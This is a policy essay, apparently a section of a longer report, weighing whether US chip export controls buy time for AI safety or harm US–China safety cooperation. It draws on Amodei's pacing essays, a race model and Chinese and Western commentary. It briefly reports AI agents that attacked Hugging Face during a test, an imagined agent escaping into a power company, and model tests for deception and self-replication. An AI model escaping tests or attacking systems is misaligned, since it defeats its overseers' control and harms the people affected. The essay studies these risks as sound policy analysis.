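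He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

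Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. That is two to four times the six months he had mentioned to ChinaTalk. He said such a delay would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study.

He also promised that a coordinated slowdown need not cost the United States its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted Beijing must not overtake, and backed chip restrictions, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. His reasons for slowing down are the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI research, while he treats China as a limit on how far the slowdown can go.

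### A six-week delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

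This is the best evidence for the third premise of the buy-time argument, because a company accepted a delay without an accident forcing it to. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In June he had called the chip controls a major contributor to that advantage. Between the two statements, he came close to saying that chip denial made part of the delay possible.

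However, Amodei doesn't say that Anthropic would have started on time if China had not been behind. A six-week delay uses up about 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. Anthropic therefore accepted a greater risk in its race with OpenAI than in its race with China.

Anthropic also seems to have put real effort into using the time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued. The company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January. Some of this work protects the lead as well as the public, since China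 has to build its own model if its spies cannot steal one.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal technology blog, is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date or will see when training starts. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed training by more than a month, and its share price rose about 7% on the day of the essay. The post concedes that index fund purchases may explain part of the rise. It also accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The post also mentions an earlier sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

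Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He expects more from Anthropic's separate commitment to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei also wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median projections, which are very uncertain.

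| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes the legal requirement alongside mandatory testing and audits, and rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The requirement would come close to the six months he once had in mind, but Congress has not passed one.

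### How China received the call for a slowdown

Chinese officials and state media answered Amodei's September essay within days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that Amodei used the same essay to ask both the industry to slow down and Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

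*China Daily*, another state newspaper, suggested that Amodei wanted to widen the technological gap and give American laboratories breathing room to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. This is very nearly the buy-time argument, from the point of view of the country that would fall behind. The newspaper complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", but it did not say that the Americans would waste the breathing room.

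These replies to Amodei therefore differ from the racing objection. A critic who believes the United States will only race should doubt that any slowdown will happen, whereas the state newspapers took the proposal seriously enough to object to its terms. TRT Haber's Turkish report, *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, also quotes *Global Times* as saying that shutting China out of AI innovation would markedly raise the risk of losing control of the technology. The quoted passage does not explain how.

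### What safety costs the leader

If safety measures are cheap, the United States can take them without giving up much of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the American safety laws then under discussion at 1% to 2% of the cost of training a model. These laws mostly require companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. The post estimates that such tests might cost OpenAI $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1%. According to people at AI companies cited in the post, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1%. Outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1%.

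The blog assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. With a 2% surcharge, an American company could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times. The blog also equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% loss of compute costs the United States about three to six days. (The calculation is log 1.02 divided by log 10, or 0.86% of the lead.)

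This is a good answer to people who oppose modest safety laws for fear of China, but it creates a problem for the buy-time argument. If the safety measures that matter would delay the United States by only six days, it hardly needs chip controls to make time for them. The argument requires the delay to be long enough that the United States needs a long lead, but not longer than that lead. A six-month delay would fit, if six months is enough for the safety work.

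Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is nowhere near long enough for that. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down as well. Chip controls could still be useful in that case.

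Other Western analysts think even a substantial slowdown would reduce the United States' lead by less than officials fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans closely. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' compute would reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

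Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, based on the supply of chips. He puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because extra chips would then work as extra researchers. He recognises that his argument could fail if export controls collapsed, or if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate.

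These estimates support Amodei's claim that the United States has time to be careful, but they also make the racing objection harder to dismiss. If American companies could slow down for months and stay ahead, Bessent's reason for not pausing is weak, and something other than China must be keeping them from slowing down.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a catastrophe. Safety slows a team down, so the model subtracts it from capability, and the team with the highest result wins.

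The teams also care who wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus a number called enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, accepting defeat has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, for the follower. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.4 − 0.2, which would give it an expected value of just under 0.2, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could expect 0.25 from losing but almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would race. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of catastrophe.

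In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Gap | Chance of safety, enmity 0.5 | Chance of safety, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 40% |

A larger gap always helps here, as Amodei would expect. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of safety from 40% to 80%. But if chip controls double the gap and also make the follower twice as unwilling to lose, the chance of safety stays at 40%. The calculation depends on the follower's enmity because the leader is guarding against being overtaken. Chinese resentment of the controls is therefore part of the safety problem, even if the resentment is unjustified.

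How cautious the leading company can be usually depends on its gap to the nearest rival. If an American company is two months behind the leader and a Chinese company is eight months behind, the American company limits the leader's caution, unless the Chinese company minds losing at least four times as much as the American one does. In the first case, pushing the Chinese company back to sixteen months would not let the leader be more cautious. This is why Amodei's proposals for American companies to slow down together matter so much to the argument for chip controls.

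Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In a model of two teams with enmity set to 1, each team is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both know both capabilities, the average chance of safety falls to a third, because the average gap between their capabilities is a third. A team that knows its rival is close knows how much safety it has to give up to win, while one that knows nothing may cut safety for no benefit. Public rankings that place Chinese models four months behind could have this effect. The result is not an argument against sharing safety research, because this model of the race leaves out learning how to make AI safer.

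The model cannot settle the racing objection, because it assumes that the leader cuts safety only as far as a rival forces it to and uses any larger lead for caution. Real companies may also skip safety work to please investors or customers, and governments may want the military advantage that comes with a longer lead. The model shows when a leader is able to be careful, but whether the leader will be careful depends on politics.

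### Jeffrey Ding's critique of Anthropic

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, cites the same model to argue against Anthropic. About two weeks after the company published *2028*, he challenged seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

Ding raises several objections to the claim that the next two years are decisive. He notes that the expected date for transformative AI had slipped since Amodei's January 2025 essay, and says that people have been predicting such AI within two years for as long as he has worked in the field. Even if it arrived, he argues, armies and economies would take a long time to absorb it, just as electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputes that China would be better than the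 United States at putting AI to use, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

One reader objected that Ding did not take the possibility of very fast progress seriously. Ding did consider AI systems that build their successors, but thought organisations would need time to adapt to them. He wrote before the summer when, by Amodei's account, such systems began to speed up AI research. His point about armies and economies would still hold if research sped up, but it matters less to someone worried about losing control of AI, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had used them.

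Ding's last objection bears most directly on the buy-time argument. Anthropic claims that neck-and-neck competition discourages responsible development, but Ding is "not convinced that a large U.S. lead in AI necessarily produces safer outcomes". He quotes Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes things worse at low capability, but "at higher capability, the effect is reversed". This is because the best of many teams is more likely to be good enough to win without cutting safety.

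The quotation does not fully support his argument, because it concerns the number of teams and Anthropic's claim concerns the distance between them. When the teams can see each other's progress, as American and Chinese developers partly can, a larger gap lowers the risk. Anthropic can also reply that a leader with a rival right behind it has no room for caution, and in the model this is true when the gap is zero. But a close race leaves some room, since Anthropic itself delayed a training run by six weeks while its American rivals were only months away.

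The model's treatment of enmity would have supported Ding's argument better. He argues similarly that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety. He thinks the loss would be greater if checks built into chips became a useful way to verify AI agreements. He accepts that the controls might still be justified, but asks Anthropic to acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

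## What chip denial does to joint work on catastrophic risk

Like Ding, Chinese scholars who work on catastrophic risk argue that tighter chip controls damage cooperation with China. They say that some dangers need work from both countries, and that restrictions destroy the trust this work depends on. This is a reply to the fourth premise, that the time gained by the controls outweighs the lost cooperation.

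A long American lead in AI would not solve some problems that cross borders. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and the people who knew would be in California. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever country's model is least likely to refuse, so good American safeguards achieve little if Chinese ones are weak.

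How much the reply matters depends on what joint work could achieve. Amodei guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. If so, controls that destroyed every chance of a treaty would still be worthwhile if the extra time made AI more than 10% safer. If they destroyed only half the benefit, the threshold would be 5%. Someone who believes, as Xiao Qian does, that no country can handle the largest risks alone would expect joint work to add much more than 10%.

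### Xiao Qian on chips and mistrust

Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in three articles in 2026 about how chip denial affects joint work on catastrophic risk. She criticises export controls in all three but never presents them as the main obstacle to that work.

The first, Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, appeared in the *South China Morning Post* on 23 April and is mostly about distillation. Xiao writes that Washington used to worry about AI safety, by which she means ethical risks and harm done by algorithms, and now worries more about strategic competition and control of technology. Americans still talk about safety, but increasingly as part of national security. She fears that "security narratives" will become "tools of exclusion", with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google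 deciding who gets advanced AI and on what terms. She lists export controls, along with advisory bodies and technical standards, among the ways Washington draws these companies into its strategy.

Xiao's complaint applies to the argument that a lead buys time for safety, because that argument justifies keeping China short of chips on safety grounds. She does not discuss the argument herself.

The May article, which warned about the language of "winning the AI race", mentions export controls once, in a list with investment restrictions and technology alliances. Xiao puts most of the blame on zero-sum thinking. She reports that Track II dialogues have "continued quietly" despite the tension. Scientists and policy experts from both countries have discussed loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, and have tried to agree on what their terms mean. She has found that many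 of them share the same fears whatever their politics. Her account is a participant's evidence that unofficial joint work survived more than three years of chip controls.

Xiao (2026) published her third article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, shortly before official talks in September. She finds contradictions in both governments' positions. Washington says it wants to discuss shared dangers, but it treats Chinese frontier AI as a threat and keeps expanding its sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for serious technical talks but has not said publicly what it wants from them, so the Americans propose much of the agenda. Xiao also describes disputes that have little to do with chips. For example, the United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese government database also reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's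 Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

She asks little of Washington. She wants the governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue", tone down talk of rivalry, and protect technical exchanges. She does not make safety work conditional on repealing existing controls. Perhaps she was being tactful with a foreign audience, but a defender of the controls could accept her advice as written and concede very little. The Commerce Department, for example, could follow much of it by publishing new rules after a meeting instead of before it.

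Xiao would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments' interests are closest. They could, for instance, agree on voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities or protect certain kinds of infrastructure. She proposes a regular technical working group on testing and incident reports to address failures of the models themselves. She also wants each country to name emergency contacts, because the people who understand a frontier model mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the power to manage a crisis.

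### Zilan Qian and the "AI safety" label

In her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab objects to calling the controls safety work at all. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, she argues that this label harms the cause of AI safety both in China and abroad. The reply mentions her anecdotes about AI researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that they would support it. She asks why people "so naturally think a person from China will help" and cites the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position.

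Her objection addresses the buy-time argument more directly than anything Xiao has written. An engineer in Hangzhou has good reason to be suspicious of joint safety tests proposed by the same people who say AI safety requires his company to have fewer chips.

The reply's writer agrees that the American researchers behaved foolishly and reconstructs their reasoning as follows. Everyone wants to reduce existential risk, the spread of powerful AI increases that risk, and export controls limit the spread, so everyone should support export controls. This argument leaves out who gets to keep the AI. People who agree that AI would be safer in fewer hands can still disagree about whose. The writer concludes that export controls are political, because they create winners and losers, but also reduce existential risk.

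This distinction is sound, since a policy can make the world safer even if the people it hurts resent it. But in practice their resentment can reduce the safety gain, as Zilan Qian argues. The writer partly accepts this, conceding that stopping China from developing frontier models "unnecessarily" hampers engagement, because current models do not seem dangerous enough to justify it. The writer instead suggests selling China no chips but letting its companies rent American computing power widely, with monitoring for dangerous uses. Washington's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres went in the opposite direction.

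The writer also argues that one country can contain China and engage with it at the same time, because different institutions do each. The US government and RAND, an American research organisation, work on the controls, while METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, lead the engagement. Chinese researchers may trust the second group even if they dislike the first. The writer ranks containment with engagement above containment alone, and engagement alone last.

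This division of labour is plausible for private organisations, and Xiao's account of the Track II dialogues supports it. It does not work between governments, because Chinese officials have to discuss AI accidents with an American official who is trying to cut their chip supply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead the American delegation to the September AI talks. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, his department also helped to draft November's chip restrictions. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he complained that month that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict certain Nvidia chips.

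The writer ranks chip denial above engagement by analogy with nuclear weapons, arguing that countries should both stop the weapons from spreading and cooperate on reactor safety and waste, but that stopping the spread matters more. But China already has models a few months behind the best American ones, so it is more like the Soviet Union after it had the bomb than a country that might be kept from getting one. In that position, the United States depends on how carefully its rival handles the technology, so engagement matters more than the ranking implies.

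### From export rules to research meetings

Chip controls could damage joint work in several ways, some of which do not depend on Chinese resentment. For one, they take up time in official meetings. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress warned both delegations against spending all their time on American complaints about distillation and Chinese complaints about export controls. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The controls make this distinction harder to draw, because Americans defend them on both grounds. Agreement would be difficult even without the controls. Zilan Qian has noted that people in China use "loss of control" in many different senses.

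In 2025 the Trump administration also blacklisted a research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Wire China, a business magazine, said this would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The Academy is a useful point of contact because it brings Chinese developers together. At its June 2024 conference, the chief executives of Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest discussed the path to artificial general intelligence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers the safety views of three scientists, including Huang Tiejun, who has led the Academy. An American laboratory with an urgent warning for Chinese developers could have reached many of them through him.

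Blacklisting an institute generally means that Americans need a licence to send it controlled goods, software or technology. Conversation remains legal and published research falls outside the export rules, but safety researchers often work with unpublished material, such as a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen. A university's lawyers may tell a researcher to avoid the institute altogether rather than work out what the rules allow. This damage to joint work is largely separable from chip denial, since Washington could keep chips from the Academy and still give its safety researchers a general licence to work with Americans.

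Xiao writes that researchers also need to be able to meet without fearing that taking part will make future travel or academic exchanges harder for them. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. She does not say which government they fear, and it could be either.

American safety tests can cause suspicion too. Anthropic's paper *2028* uses the Commerce Department's test of the safeguards on DeepSeek's R1 to support its case for tighter policy towards China. Jones (2026), of the research group Failure-First, thinks the test's finding points in the right direction but is distorted by how the testers deployed the models, their emphasis on the worst case and their choice of American models for comparison. Even if the finding is fair, a Chinese company can see that a safety test of its model became an argument for denying it chips. The Commerce Department also writes the export rules,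 so a Chinese developer would be rash to tell it frankly about its model's faults.

The controls also give Americans a reason to withhold safety research from China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that many safety methods also make models more useful. People can use a test for hacking skills to train a model to hack, and training on human ratings can promote Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. If Washington relies on that shortage to keep its lead, any research that reduces the need for chips becomes more sensitive, including some safety research. China would then receive less help even if its government did not resent the controls.

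RAND therefore recommends starting with topics such as incident reporting, risk management, and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required in some form. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that the risks and benefits of cooperation vary by area. Incident reports reveal much less about how to build an efficient model than interpretability research does, so chip controls should do less harm to cooperation on incident reporting.

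### When rivals cooperate without trust

The Chinese reply assumes that joint work needs trust. Qi Haotian, an associate professor of international relations at Peking University, has a theory of when it might not. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi (2025) classifies relations between AI powers by the level of the risk they face (how much harm it could do) and its identifiability (how likely people are to recognise it). Testing can usually find a coding error or a data leak, but harm that builds up slowly, or arises when several AI systems interact, is much harder to spot in advance.

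| | High risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to identify** | Joint control, as with AI and nuclear weapons | Joint development, as with smart factories |
| **Hard to identify** | Race and confrontation, as with some autonomous weapons | Cautious separation, as with AI's use of electricity |

Qi expects rivals to cooperate on grave, easily recognised dangers even when they lack strategic trust. They do so to prevent mistakes, without wanting to develop the technology together. When a grave danger is hard to recognise, he expects each side to suspect the other's intentions, strengthen its defences and restrict technology. He counts American export controls among these responses, along with limits on exchanges and pressure on Chinese companies. His theory therefore treats restrictions largely as a result of mistrust, though he also warns that pursuing a one-sided advantage too far works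 against stable development.

The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion by considering Beijing's interests. It argues that talks about slowing AI development require mutual self-interest, not trust. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Party probably considers an American company the most likely source. Beijing could therefore want to know how Washington supervises American companies, however much it resents the chip controls.

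Qi's theory predicts a race over misalignment, the risk for which Amodei wants to buy time, because misalignment could be extremely harmful but is hard to identify by testing. But Qi says that a risk can change category as people get better at recognising it. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 may have had this effect. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it by far the most visceral evidence yet of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. Xiao adds that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain the attack. Two months later the governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Qi's theory would predict, although they had agreed to resume talks before the attack.

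The theory can also support the Chinese reply. Scientists get better at recognising misalignment by comparing tests and studying each other's accidents. If American restrictions and Chinese suspicion prevent this, the danger stays hard to see and the countries keep racing. Trust would then matter most while the evidence of danger is still uncertain. Once the evidence is overwhelming, self-interest might be enough to stop the race, but there might be little time left to act.

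### Official talks under the controls

All of the official AI talks took place while chip controls were in force, so their history partly tests the claim that denial prevents joint work. Qi gives the dates for the Biden years, and Xiao says no official AI dialogue took place between May 2024 and the agreement of May 2026. The September results in the table come from China's Commerce Ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

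| Date | Chip policy | Official contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | |
| October 2023 | Second round | |
| November 2023 | | Xi and Biden agree to start a dialogue |
| May 2024 | | First official dialogue, in Geneva |
| November 2024 | | Xi and Biden stress human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | Third round | |
| 2025 | H20 sales halted, then allowed; Beijing Academy blacklisted | |
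| January 2026 | H200 sales become possible | |
| May 2026 | | Xi and Trump agree to resume dialogue |
| September 2026 | | Talks held; incident channel agreed |
| 16 November 2026 | New rule on overseas data centres | |
| 19 November 2026 | | Xi and Trump promise more cooperation on AI |

Chip controls have not stopped officials from meeting. Xi and Biden agreed to start a dialogue about a month after the second round of controls. In November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule, but Xi still met Trump three days after Washington announced the rule. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Beijing was willing, at least in public, to treat chips and safety as separate matters.

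It is much harder to say whether the controls delayed the talks or made them less useful. The third round of controls came 16 days after Xi and Biden met and discussed nuclear weapons, and talks resumed only after Washington had made the H200 easier to buy. That order fits Xiao's view. But the gap in official talks began in May 2024, half a year before the third round, and spanned a change of American president. Washington also allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but the governments took another ten months to agree to resume talks. Too much else changed to attribute the timing to chip policy.

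The achievements are also small for three years. The nuclear statement concerns a danger that both governments already understood, and it does not commit either of them to share safety research. The September talks were part of trade consultations that also covered tariffs. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the talks. The governments clearly achieved one, the emergency channel, and set a date in November for another round. The think tank had also wanted, among other things, a shared definition of a genuine security threat and a commitment to publish research on alignment and control.

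Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be much closer to the joint work safety researchers want. The Shenzhen summit nine days later produced friendly statements and a pledge of more cooperation, but no major breakthrough.

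The meetings also influenced the controls. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. Asked in the days before the summit how hard to press Beijing, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". That was close to Xiao's advice, although the Commerce Department issued the overseas data-centre rule that same day. If officials soften the controls to protect the talks, cooperation erodes some of the American lead, and anyone making the buy-time argument has to account for that loss too.

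### Whether talks go better from a large lead

Anthropic believes that engagement on safety works best when the United States is far ahead. If so, chip controls could help joint work in the long run even if they annoy Beijing now.

Xiao's own account gives this some support. She thinks the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models helps explain the anxiety in Washington. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Americans were shocked by how close it came to their best models, the argument over distillation became fiercer, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The United States might have reacted more calmly if it had felt secure. But Washington imposed the first chip controls in 2022, before DeepSeek or Kimi caused alarm, so feeling secure does not guarantee restraint.

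A lead may also give China a reason to talk. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said after the Shenzhen summit that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. On this view, the controls made Beijing keener on friendly relations. But Beijing wanted relief from the controls, and it might not accept limits on its own AI in exchange. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

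The Cold War example in RAND's commentary counts against Anthropic's argument. The United States gave the Soviet Union, its strongest rival, technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. RAND attributes the success partly to earlier contact between experts. The United States had a much larger nuclear lead over China and Pakistan, but a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with both, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. If AI is similar, Washington would do better to build working relationships now than to wait until it has a two-year lead.

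Anthropic's claim also holds only if the country in the lead is willing to make a deal. In September Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A larger lead would make it safer for him to accept limits but would also give him more to lose by accepting them, and so far he has talked mostly about what he could lose.

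## Exclusion from chips and China's part in shared safety norms

Safety practices can spread without talks between governments, because developers copy each other and regulators borrow each other's rules. Another reply to the fourth premise is that denying China chips also hinders this spread, because a country shut out of the hardware has less reason to follow the rules of those who shut it out.

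Chinese officials hint at a link between chip exclusion and shared safety norms more often than they argue for one. On 15 September 2026, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that no country or company could find effective solutions "on its own" and that the United Nations should play the main role, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says major countries need to build mutual trust and learn from each other's governance. Neither mentioned chips, but a Chinese government framework published that week counts export controls among the safety risks of AI.

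### How exclusion could weaken a norm

A safety norm is a practice that developers follow and expect other developers to follow. For example, a company might test whether its new model would help someone make a nerve agent, and publish the result. It might set a risk threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises to add safeguards or stop. It might also report incidents, such as an agent breaking out of a test, so that others can look for the same fault. A norm is shared if developers in both countries follow it, whether or not a treaty requires it.

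Denying China chips could weaken shared safety norms by causing resentment. A Chinese developer may ask why it should accept limits drafted by American companies that lobby to keep it short of chips, and a Chinese regulator may not want to be seen copying those limits.

Denying China chips also reduces US leverage, because the United States can attach conditions only to chips it is willing to sell. When it opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, it set conditions on volumes and on testing the chips. It could also have asked buyers to publish safety tests of the models they trained, but it did not.

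Withholding goods can also provide leverage, if the other side believes it can still obtain them by making concessions. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the West's hold on chipmaking equipment was "a decisive point of strategic leverage". But Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, asks how the United States can keep China behind for as long as possible, and does not propose trading any of that leverage for safety rules. Beijing has little reason to make concessions for machines it expects never to get.

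The last mechanism is technical separation. Checks built into American chips might one day show what those chips are being used to train, but they cannot cover Huawei's chips. A softer tone from Washington could ease resentment, but inspectors still could not read records that Huawei's chips do not keep.

### What China has built

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

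Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem set up to test companies' models for dangerous abilities, although several of its members run tests of their own. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk, but that the government backs them mostly because it wants a role in global discussions.

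A government that wants to take part in international talks on AI safety has a reason to adopt shared norms even if it cannot buy chips, but it loses that reason if it is shut out of the talks. The United States launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024 without China. The following year it blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the association that China had created to talk to those institutes. These decisions may have discouraged Chinese participation more than the limits on chips did.

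Chinese experts sit on some shared bodies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors. According to China Daily, the report highlighted China's government framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. Beijing is also building its own bodies, chiefly the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments in December 2024, the same month the United States imposed its third round of chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that the commitments closely resembled pledges by companies elsewhere. Zhipu had already joined a set of international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

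Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went into more detail in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models against these lines. The tests covered help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, as well as deception, self-replication and persuasion. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. According to the American newsletter Import AI, the findings resembled those of Western laboratories.

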